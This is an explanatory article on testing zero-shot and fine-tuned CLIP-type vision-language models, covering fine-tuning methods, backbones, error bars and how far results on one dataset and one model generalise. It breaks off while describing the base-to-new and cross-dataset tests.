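# Testing zero-shot and fine-tuned vision-language models on more than one dataset and model

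## What are zero-shot testing and fine-tuning of a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network pretrained on images paired with text, which can relate new images to words. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which matches images to captions. Zero-shot testing measures how well such a model sorts images into categories when it is given the category names but no labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled images from the task, or training a small part added to it. Much of the research proposes ways to do slightly better at zero-shot classification or fine-tuning, and the usual evidence is accuracy on an image dataset.

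### How a CLIP-type model learns and classifies

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover a broad range of concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

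Each step of contrastive pretraining takes 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. Only 32,768 of the roughly one billion combinations are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for all the others. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with a maximum of 1. The captions already exist, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Here, a CLIP-type model is any model with this two-encoder design.

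Classification reuses the same matching. Someone with a dataset of $K$ classes puts each class name into a sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder produces one vector $w_i$ per class. The image encoder produces a vector $f$ for the image $x$. The most similar class wins, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(y=i \mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

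The temperature $\tau$ is a number that the model learns in pretraining. Suppose a photograph of a cat has invented similarities of 0.27 with "cat", 0.24 with "dog" and 0.15 with "car". With $\tau=0.01$, the lowest value that CLIP's training permits, the exponents become 27, 24 and 15, and the probabilities are about 95.3% for "cat", 4.7% for "dog" and almost 0% for "car". With $\tau=1$, they are about 35%, 34% and 31%. "Cat" has the highest probability in both cases, so the temperature affects how confident the model looks but not its accuracy, which depends only on the top class.

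Adding "lynx" to the list of classes takes one more sentence and no training. But the softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so if "lynx" is not listed, the model will assign a photo of a lynx to another class, such as "cat".

Zero-shot accuracy depends on the sentence around the class name. A bare name can be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains both. Radford and colleagues found that writing "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and that averaging the text vectors from 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Two papers can therefore report different zero-shot accuracies for the same model if they use different sentences.

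With those sentences, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those images. The same CLIP model was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue images and counting objects, which are the kinds of tasks people use fine-tuning for.

### Ways of fine-tuning

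The formula uses the image vector $f$ and the class vectors $w_i$. Fine-tuning methods differ in which of these they change and how freely they can change them.

Fine-tuning all the weights gives training the most freedom to change the model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that starts with the text encoder's class vectors as the classifier, then trains both the classifier and the whole image encoder. Linear probing takes less computation because it leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its output. Zero-shot CLIP is already a linear classifier, so linear probing keeps its formula but learns the $w_i$ from labelled images instead of computing them from text.

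Prompt learning adapts a vision-language model by changing the input to its text encoder. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors. The text encoder takes these vectors plus the class name and produces $w_i$ as before, and all of the model's own weights stay fixed. With four such vectors, training adjusts only 2,048 numbers, while the model has about 150 million. Because the class name is still part of the input, the learned vectors can also be used with a new class name, whereas a linear classifier cannot predict a class that was absent from its training data.

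Adapters modify the output of a frozen encoder. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) proposed them as an alternative to prompt learning. A small trainable network $\Phi$ takes the encoder's output vector $v$ and computes a correction, giving the new vector $v+\alpha\,\Phi(v)$, where $\alpha$ scales the correction.

Low-rank fine-tuning adapts layers inside the encoders. It keeps the original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to $W$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-2 update has 3,072 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) applies the technique to CLIP with small training sets.

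Most of this work is few-shot, meaning that training uses a handful of labelled images per class, commonly between 1 and 16. On ImageNet, 16 shots is 16,000 images, a little over 1% of the training set. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did as well, on average over 20 datasets, as a linear classifier trained on four images per class with the same image encoder. Training on one or two images per class can therefore give worse results than using no labelled images. A picture of a dog may also show a lawn and a ball, and the picture alone doesn't show which of them the label refers to, whereas the word "dog" does. CoOp keeps the class name in its prompt, which may be part of why it needs so few images. Zhou and colleagues found that, with 16 shots, it beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets.

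*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) showed that when fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on so few images fails, the cause is mostly the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning beat representative prompt-learning and low-rank methods. The standard view for years had been that full fine-tuning on so few images must overfit.

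### Why fine-tuning can damage a model

Training a model on one task can make it worse at things it could do before, which is usually called catastrophic forgetting. For example, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP's largest image encoder on ImageNet, and its accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 86.2%. But its average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on five datasets with ImageNet-type classes but different images, such as sketches, paintings, and household objects in odd places. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed this drop.

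*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for the effect in its title, which a small invented example can illustrate. Suppose the right answer for an input $(a,b)$ is $2a+2b$, and the pretrained encoder outputs $a+b$, which is correct except for a factor of 2. A classifier multiplies this output by a number $v$. Now suppose every training example has $b=0$.

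- Linear probing can only change $v$. It learns $v=2$, and the result, $2a+2b$, is right everywhere.
- Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and the encoder's weight on $a$ together. It ends near $v=1.25$ with an encoder output of $1.6a+b$. On the training data this is perfect, since $1.25\times1.6=2$. Elsewhere it gives $2a+1.25b$, which is wrong.

The weight on $b$ did not change because no training example contained $b$, while training had set the classifier to a value that suited the altered weight on $a$. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments on ten pairs of datasets, full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing on images like the training images, but 7 points less accurate on images of another kind.

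This mechanism can't fully explain the drop for CLIP, though, because it depends on a classifier that starts out bad. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's own text-derived classifier and still saw the drop. They also found that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is a partial remedy. An equal average of the two scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the five shifted datasets, better than either model in both cases.

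Training can reduce performance on other classes even when the model's weights are frozen. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* that CoOp's learned vectors fit the classes in the training data and often work worse on other classes than a plain hand-written sentence. Because the weights haven't changed, removing the vectors restores the original model.

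### Generative vision-language models

A CLIP-type model only scores texts that someone else supplies, while generative vision-language models, the kind behind chatbots that accept photographs, write their own. According to *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), developers usually build a generative model by connecting an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model and training the combination on instructions that involve images. The resulting model can caption a picture or answer questions about it. To test it on classification, researchers ask it a question and check the written reply, so the formula above does not apply directly, and the wording of the question and the rule for marking replies become part of the test. Li and colleagues reserve "vision-language model" for the CLIP type and call the others multimodal large language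 models, but many other authors use the first term for both.

### The main backbones

The backbone is the pretrained model to which a method is applied. Backbones differ in architecture, size and pretraining data. Names such as ViT-B/16 describe the image encoder. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. "B" means the base size ("L" is large), and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

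OpenAI's CLIP models are the oldest family and the one most fine-tuning papers use. OpenAI published the weights but not the 400 million training pairs. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the same architectures on up to about 2.3 billion pairs from LAION, a public collection. At size L/14, the two models score about the same on ImageNet (75.5% for OpenAI's, 75.2% for the LAION model), but the LAION model is better at finding the right image for a caption (71.1% against 61.1%). Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this gap, because the training recipes were otherwise similar and batch size, the main remaining difference, had only small effects in their checks.

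Google's SigLIP changed the training objective. In CLIP, each image's true caption competes with all the other captions in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treat every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? This needs less memory and works better with small batches. In zero-shot use the most similar class still wins. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept that objective and added several others, including captioning and predicting hidden parts of the image, and trained on text in 109 languages. They also compared the families at equal size:

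| Family | Pretraining data | Objective | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million pairs, private | contrastive | 68.3% |
| LAION-trained CLIP | up to 2.3 billion pairs, public | contrastive | 70.2% |
| SigLIP | WebLI (Google's private collection), English part | yes-or-no per pair | 76.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI, 109 languages | yes-or-no per pair, plus captioning and others | 78.2% |

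New model families continue to appear, such as *Perception Encoder*, which covers video as well as images. The choice of backbone also affects how much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found that models pretrained on the largest web collections could lose more robustness when fine-tuned on a small dataset than models pretrained on less data.

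### A gain of 4.8 points

Here is the sort of result that a reader of this literature meets all the time. Zhou and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, took OpenAI's CLIP at size ViT-B/16 and trained CoOp's vectors on 16 images from each ImageNet class. Accuracy on ImageNet went from 66.7% to 71.5%. (The starting figure is below the 68.3% in the table for the same model, probably because it comes from a single hand-written sentence and the table's from an average over many. Against the better wording the gain would be 3.2 points.)

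Suppose you want to sort satellite photographs with SigLIP 2. Without any labelled images, SigLIP 2 scores nearly 7 points higher on ImageNet than the fine-tuned CLIP of the same size. You can't tell from that figure alone whether learned vectors would add another 4.8 points to SigLIP 2's accuracy, add nothing, or lower it. Researchers have standard protocols for parts of this question, including base-to-new, cross-dataset and domain generalisation tests.

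## What does a result on one dataset and one model leave open?

CoOp's 4.8-point gain came from one dataset and one backbone. To see how much it implies about other cases, split a gain into parts. Imagine trying a method on every dataset $d$ with every model $m$, and each time noting how many points of accuracy it adds. Each gain is a sum:

$$g_{dm}=\mu+a_d+b_m+c_{dm}+\varepsilon_{dm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average gain over all datasets and models. The dataset effect $a_d$ is the difference between its average gain on dataset $d$ and $\mu$, and the model effect $b_m$ is the same difference for model $m$. Say $\mu$ is 2 points, the dataset effect is +3 for satellite photographs, and the model effect is −1 for SigLIP 2. You would then expect a gain of 4 points on satellite photographs with SigLIP 2. If the method reliably gains only 1 point there, the interaction $c_{dm}$, which is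 specific to that pairing, is −3 points. (Researchers also use "interaction" more loosely, for any dependence of a method's gain on the dataset or model.) The last term, $\varepsilon_{dm}$, is noise, the variation between repeats of the same test on the same dataset and model. *AI Cartography* (2026) fits an equation of this kind to leaderboard scores, with terms for a model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor and the tuning decisions.

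A study of one dataset and one model yields a single gain, $g$, which doesn't show how much is due to the method and how much to the choice of dataset or model. A gain of 4 points could come from a method that gains 4 points everywhere, or from a useless method tested on a dataset that happened to favor it.

A result on one dataset can depend heavily on which dataset was chosen. Replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder with the deeper ResNet-101, without fine-tuning, can serve as an example method. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) lists the zero-shot accuracy of both encoders on 11 datasets. The deeper encoder gains 7.4 points on photographs of cars and loses 5.5 on DTD, a dataset of textures. Someone who tested only on cars would have reported a big improvement, but the average gain across the 11 datasets is 0.8 points, with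 a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

### What the error bar covers

Careful papers put an error bar on the gain, usually computed from the number of test images. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is roughly how far the measured accuracy tends to be from the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. With $p=0.7$ and $n=10{,}000$, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points.

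A gain is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own standard error, here 0.46 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores, which here is $\sqrt{0.46^2+0.46^2}=0.65$ points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.3 points, in each direction.

In practice ±1.3 is close to a worst case, because both versions of the model classify the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. Miller recommends computing the interval from the difference on each image. Suppose the method corrects the model's answer on 7% of the images and introduces an error on 3%. The gain is still 4 points, but the interval shrinks to about ±0.6.

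If someone repeats the test with 10,000 fresh images from the same dataset, only the noise term $\varepsilon_{dm}$ changes, because the dataset and the model are the same. The error bar estimates the spread between such repetitions, so it can only reflect $\varepsilon_{dm}$. With more and more images, the measured gain settles on $\mu+a_d+b_m+c_{dm}$, which may be far from $\mu$.

The error bar from one run doesn't cover the variation between runs. Pairing makes the comparison within that run more precise, but you need repeated runs to estimate how much runs differ, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains. In few-shot fine-tuning, that means training again on a different small random set of images.

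*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) reports a test in which the language model GPT-4 was asked to count how many times "mango" appeared in each of 500 random lists of 20 items. It answered 48.2% correctly, with a margin of error of ±4.4 points by the usual formula. Rewording the prompt so that the list came before the question raised accuracy to 76.2%, a change more than six times the margin. The usual formula accounts for variation between lists but not between wordings, so the paper treats its margin as only a lower bound on the real one.

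This is an old mistake in psychology, called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter tests many people on a fixed set of nouns and verbs, finds that they do better on the nouns, and concludes that nouns are easier. A second experimenter using different words could find the opposite, with equal statistical significance. Testing more people doesn't help, because the problem is the choice of words. For a vision-language model, the test images are like the people and the dataset is like the set of words.

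Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks of AI agents, where a score depends on the language model, the tasks, and the "scaffold", the software that lets the model use tools. They computed reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of particular model-and-scaffold combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1, because each benchmark would still include only a few scaffolds.

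### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a method gains 4 points on one dataset with one model, using 10,000 test images at about 70% accuracy. The error bar on the gain is at most ±1.3 points, so the paper can report a gain of between 2.7 and 5.3 points, which looks convincing.

Suppose now that the method's gains vary with a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets, 3 points across models and 2 points from the interaction. How far might the observed 4 lie from the overall mean $\mu$? Independent sources of variation add up as squares:

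$$5^2+3^2+2^2+0.65^2\approx 38.4,\qquad \sqrt{38.4}\approx 6.2,\qquad 1.96\times 6.2\approx 12$$

So the 95% interval for the overall mean is 4 ± 12, or about −8 to +16. Noise from the limited number of test images accounts for 0.4 of the variance of 38.4, about 1%, so even a million test images would leave the interval at ±12.

The chance of a loss on a new dataset and model depends on two sources of uncertainty. Your estimate of $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 6.2, and the gain in the new case varies around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+9+4}$, also about 6.2. Together they give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{38.4+38}\approx 8.7$. Your best guess is a gain of 4 points, so zero lies $4/8.7\approx0.46$ standard deviations below it. A normal distribution has about 32% of its area below that point, so despite its convincing error bar, the method has roughly one chance in three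 of making things worse in the new case.

Changing only the model or only the dataset is safer than changing both. The chance of a loss falls to 22% if you change the model, because the dataset effect stays the same, and to 30% if you change the dataset.

These figures depend quite a lot on the assumed spreads. If all three are halved, the interval for the mean is about ±6 and the chance of a loss is 18%. The study can't show which spreads are right, because one dataset and one model give no spread to observe. Estimating them takes several datasets and several models, which also narrow the interval. The interaction may also be larger than in my example, where I assumed it accounts for a tenth of the variance.

 

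*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six language models on four benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance in scores, though this estimate is rough because there were so few models.

The 32% also applies only if you knew nothing about the method beforehand. Most people who have read a lot of these papers expect modest gains. Suppose you would have guessed an average gain of 1 point, give or take 2, before seeing the result. The 4-point result should then raise your estimate of $\mu$ only to about 1.3, and the chance of a loss in a new case is 42%. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) makes the related argument that thinking about how an effect varies often lowers your expectation of its average. For example, a method that adds 6 points on a third of datasets and nothing on the others has an average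 gain of 2 points.

I think it makes sense to include a standard deviation across datasets, even though nobody draws datasets at random from a population. Experimental psychologists have met the objection that, without random selection, such a term has no clear meaning for the words and pictures they show to people. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) answers that random selection isn't required. It is enough that the researcher could have chosen other stimuli and wants the conclusion to cover them.

 

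A result on one dataset and one model doesn't settle which datasets belong to the population. This matters because results probably vary less across collections of everyday photographs than across photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

### Four kinds of validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a vocabulary for these problems, which they adapted from the social sciences. They start from a training recipe $\psi$, meaning everything about how someone trains a model that they can control: architecture, data, optimiser, random seeds and so on. A treatment $a$ is a change to the recipe, and $y$ is the outcome, such as accuracy on a benchmark. The recipe-specific effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

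$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi]$$

The symbol $\emptyset$ means leaving the recipe unchanged. In the CoOp example, $\psi$ includes the CLIP backbone and training on 16 images per class, $a$ replaces a hand-written sentence with learned vectors, and $y$ is accuracy on ImageNet. The definition includes $\psi$, so an effect is always specific to a recipe.

König and colleagues then ask four things about a study:

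- **Statistical validity:** does the estimate reliably reflect the true quantity, given a finite and noisy sample? Error bars and repeated runs belong here.
- **Internal validity:** did the treatment cause the difference? Part of CoOp's 4.8 points comes from a weak baseline, a single hand-written sentence.
- **External validity:** is the effect the same for the recipe you care about, $\tau(a,y;\psi')=\tau(a,y;\psi)$? This fails if the gain depends on the backbone.
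- **Construct validity:** do the treatment and the outcome stand for what the research question is about? ImageNet accuracy may be a poor stand-in for "recognising what is in a picture".

A good study of one dataset and one model can be statistically and internally sound by training with and without the method, keeping everything else equal, and repeating the runs. König and colleagues say much the same about experiments with small models that stand in for large ones. These experiments are statistically and internally sound by design, and the risk is that their results won't carry over to the large models. More experiments on the small models can't remove that risk, so someone has to run the experiment on the large model.

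It is less clear whether a change of dataset concerns external or construct validity. Here, external validity means the degree to which a finding holds for datasets, models or settings other than those studied. In few-shot fine-tuning, the dataset supplies both the training images, which are part of the recipe, and the test images, which define the outcome. A new dataset therefore raises questions of both kinds of validity, and König and colleagues accept that the line between them can be blurry.

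Their framework also shows why even a perfect estimate of $\mu$ would not be enough for someone with a particular task. The average effect over many recipes equals the effect for one recipe only if the effect doesn't vary or that recipe happens to be average. Someone who wants to sort satellite photographs with SigLIP 2 needs $\mu+a_d+b_m+c_{dm}$ for that dataset and model.

### Failures in practice

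*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that re-examined evaluations across machine learning, from computer vision to recommender systems. It sorts the failures into internal ones, which arise within a single "learning problem" (a dataset plus a metric), and external ones, which concern the relation between learning problems. Readers of a new method usually want to know about what the paper calls algorithm transfer, which is whether a method that beats its baseline on one learning problem also does so on the next.

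Several of the internal failures involve the backbone. In deep metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, researchers re-ran competing methods with the same architecture and tuning budget, and the differences between the best methods became marginal. Much of the apparent progress had come from newer papers using a better network, such as ResNet-50 instead of GoogleNet.

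Some models fail on outside data because they rely on quirks of the original dataset. Classifiers that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat the condition, and their performance fell by over 20% on the clinically relevant images. In a dataset of questions about pictures, answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a..." is correct 87% of the time. Error bars computed on those test images would not reveal either problem.

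Liao and colleagues also counted how many datasets papers use. In a random sample of 140 papers from four large conferences between 2016 and 2021, 103 compared methods on benchmarks. Those papers used 4.1 datasets on average, but more than 65% used three or fewer. In a 2022 follow-up, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt ask authors to limit their claims to what the evidence supports, and expect reviewers to enforce this because authors gain from strong claims. They also list a question that was open at the time and bears directly on CLIP: how should a comparison of a method's results on two datasets account for the pretraining data that both results share?

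Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score alone supports only a narrow conclusion. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a psychological test. If the test data are independent of the model and numerous enough, the score measures how the model would do on more data of the same kind. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers must state and defend. For example, to conclude from higher ImageNet accuracy that a model is better at image classification, you must assume that the result holds on other relevant datasets and that ImageNet represents the task well. There is reason to doubt the second assumption, since 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds and about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label.

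Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet accuracies don't carry over to image classification in general but that rankings of models mostly do. This supports a claim like "method A beats method B" more than one like "method A adds 4 points". In a study they cite, experts gave ImageNet pictures several labels where appropriate, and the models kept their order but the gains between them shrank. The paper's evidence mostly concerns networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Rankings of few-shot methods for CLIP could well be less stable, because those methods often differ by a point or two.

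### What one case can prove

A 4-point gain on one dataset with one model shows that a method can help, provided the comparison is fair and the gain is larger than the noise. Such a result can be important. For example, testing zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet alone was enough to show that a classifier could match ResNet-50 without ImageNet's labels.

One case can also refute a universal claim. Mrabah and colleagues' success with full fine-tuning was enough to overturn the view that it must overfit on a few images per class, whether or not their result holds for every other backbone. A counterexample needs statistical and internal validity, but not external validity. A loss of 1 point with an error bar of ±1.3 does not refute a claim, and neither does a loss caused by a bug or a badly tuned learning rate.

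A counterexample doesn't show how common such cases are. If learned vectors lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy on one set of satellite photographs, that would disprove the claim that they always help, but they might still help on nineteen datasets out of twenty. One failed attempt also doesn't show that a method can't work, since it might work with another dataset or optimiser.

Claims in papers seldom include "always" or "can". They are more like "learned prompts improve few-shot classification", which most readers take to mean that learned prompts usually help, or help on average. That is a claim about $\mu$ and the spread around it. In the worked example, one result left $\mu$ anywhere between −8 and +16.

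## How are models tested across several datasets?

Researchers test on several datasets to see how much performance varies between them. To test models without further training, they use evaluation suites, fixed collections of datasets on which they score every model the same way. Most papers on fine-tuning methods follow a few standard protocols, which specify the datasets, the number of training images and the test classes.

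### Zero-shot suites

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets and compared it with more than 50 existing vision systems. The tasks included reading text in pictures, recognising actions in videos and working out where a photograph was taken. Visual N-Grams, a 2017 system that also classified images without task-specific training, had results on three datasets.

On 27 of the datasets, they compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50 features of all the labelled training images. CLIP scored higher on 16. The margins varied a lot, even among tasks that all involve telling similar things apart. CLIP was more than 20 points ahead on cars and food, but more than 10 points behind on flowers and aircraft. Radford and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's web captions and ImageNet's labels cover these subjects to different degrees.

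They also estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier on CLIP's own features needs to match zero-shot CLIP. The estimates ranged from less than one, for flowers and for satellite images, to about 184, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. The rule of thumb that zero-shot CLIP matches a classifier trained on about four labelled images per class is therefore a poor guide to any particular dataset.

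The table shows how much one model's accuracy varies across the 11 datasets that most fine-tuning papers use. It gives each dataset's class count and the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from the survey by Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images at 16 per class (rounded) | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general photographs | 1,000 | 16,000 | 66.7% |
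| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 101 | 1,600 | 93.6% |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 590 | 86.9% |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | 3,100 | 66.1% |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 102 | 1,600 | 67.0% |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 1,600 | 82.9% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 1,600 | 23.2% |
| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | 6,400 | 65.6% |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 750 | 45.0% |
| EuroSAT | land use in satellite images | 10 | 160 | 50.4% |
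| UCF101 | human actions | 101 | 1,600 | 65.2% |

CLIP gets 94% on Caltech101 and 23% on FGVC-Aircraft, even though the two datasets have about the same number of classes and guessing would score about 1% on both. Caltech101 involves telling a piano from an elephant, while FGVC-Aircraft involves telling a Boeing 737-300 from a 737-400, which differ mostly in length. Part of the gap probably comes from the image encoder. Across their datasets, Radford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same features with all the labels.

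### Prompt wording

A zero-shot score depends on the model, the list of class names, and the prompt sentence used with them. Two datasets in the original CLIP tests, Flowers102 and a set of German traffic signs, had only numbers for their classes, so someone had to supply names before a zero-shot test was possible.

Because a class name alone can be ambiguous, Radford and colleagues adapted the sentence to the dataset. They added "a type of pet" for OxfordPets, wrote "a satellite photo of" for satellite images, and put quotation marks around the text to be recognised in reading tasks. Using better sentences and averaging over many of them raised average accuracy across 36 datasets by almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the computation.

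Prompt wording probably also explains why published zero-shot scores for the same model differ. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), an overview of prompt-learning methods, lists CLIP ViT-B/16 at 71.3% on flowers, 86.1% on food and 62.6% on scenes. Li and colleagues report 67.0%, 82.9% and 65.6%. The two averages over the ten datasets other than ImageNet differ by only half a point (65.1% and 64.6%), but the gap on a single dataset reaches 4 points, more than many new methods gain.

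According to Zhou and colleagues, the hand-written sentence for each dataset had been tuned intensively using all the classes in the test data. Plain CLIP, the usual baseline for fine-tuning methods, is therefore "zero-shot" only in the sense that the model trained on no labelled images.

### From VTAB to MIEB

Few researchers assemble a suite of datasets from scratch. Suites often include VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark of 2019, which has 19 tasks. Some are ordinary classification, some use specialised images such as medical or satellite images, and eight are "structured" tasks, such as counting the objects in a scene or estimating the distance to the nearest car. VTAB was designed for models that learn each task from labelled examples. DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for comparing pretraining datasets, has a broader suite. CLIP Benchmark, a software library by Cherti and others, runs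 zero-shot tests and linear probes with the same code for every model, which removes one source of accidental differences.

Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, used all three. They trained CLIP models with 30 combinations of image and text encoder sizes and tested them on 40 datasets, most of them from DataComp's suite. The 40 included ImageNet, five variants of it, the VTAB tasks, and two datasets for matching photographs with captions. For zero-shot testing they used only 28. They dropped a set of facial expressions and 11 VTAB datasets because DataComp's results had shown that CLIP-type models do no better than guessing on them. The 11 were nine structured datasets, two of which came from splitting one VTAB task, plus eye disease and tumour detection.

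Tumour detection, for example, has two classes, so a model that guesses gets about 50%. If two models both guess, the one with the higher score was lucky, and the dataset adds only noise to the comparison. Radford and colleagues had already doubted whether zero-shot accuracy means much on a task like this, since almost no human could do it without examples either.

However, dropping such datasets can mislead readers who take the average as a measure of general ability. If a model averages 70% on the 28 remaining datasets and 20% on the 12 dropped ones, its average over all 40 is 55%. Only the lower figure reflects the model's inability to count. The list of dropped datasets is also based on models from 2023, so if a later model had learned to count, its zero-shot average would not reflect that.

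Char and colleagues kept all 12 datasets in their linear probes, where a classifier trains on labelled images and so can learn the task. For most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder beyond a certain size lowered average zero-shot performance. Linear probing showed no such decline because it doesn't use the text encoder to classify images.

The datasets in a suite can differ in size and scoring rule, which is easy to miss from the average alone. DTD has 1,880 test images in this suite and ImageNet has 50,000. At 45% accuracy, the standard error on DTD is about 1.1 points, five times that on ImageNet, but both count equally in the average. For pets, flowers and aircraft, Char and colleagues average the per-class accuracies so that common classes don't dominate. For most other datasets, they use plain accuracy.

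*MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader suite that tests 50 models on 130 tasks in 38 languages. Only 23 of the tasks are zero-shot classification. The others include finding images that match a text, grouping similar images, and reading documents. No model led in every category. Voyage-multimodal-3, a generative vision-language model adapted to output vectors, had the best overall average at 62.5. But it scored 58.2 on zero-shot classification, where the best CLIP-type models reached 70.8. The adapted generative models did particularly badly at telling apart similar classes, such as bird species.

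The overall average gives each category the same weight, whether it contains 45 tasks or 5. Xiao and colleagues also offer a 51-task version that takes less compute. E5-V ranks second on the full version and fourth on the shorter one.

### Few-shot tests on the eleven datasets

For a few-shot test, researchers draw the training images at random from every class and measure accuracy on the dataset's ordinary test images. Papers often report results for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, usually averaged over three random samples.

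The 11 datasets in the table vary widely in training set size, and gains over plain CLIP also vary widely between datasets. In Li and colleagues' survey, UPT, which learns prompts for the image and text encoders together, averages 82.3% on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 64.6% for plain CLIP. It gains 40 points on satellite images and 30 on flowers, but about 2 on food and on everyday objects, where CLIP already did well.

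A few-shot test measures how well a method learns the classes it trains on, but not how well the learned vectors work with new class names. Prompt learning's advantage over a linear classifier is that it can handle new class names.

### Three tests of generalisation

The usual way of finding out goes back to the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which brought together three tests.

**Base-to-new test.** For each of the 11 datasets, they split the classes into two equal halves, base and new, and trained on 16 images from each base class. They then measured accuracy separately on test images of the base classes and of the new classes, each time allowing only that half's class names as answers. For EuroSAT, this means training on 80 images of five kinds of land, then testing on those five and, separately, on five others. The test shows whether fine-tuning on some classes helps or harms accuracy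 on the rest, which matters, for example, to a shop that will add new products after training its classifier.

**Cross-dataset test.** The vectors are learned from 16 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then applied to the other ten datasets without further training. This shows whether what the method learned from general photographs helps, or at least does no harm, on textures, aircraft or satellite images.

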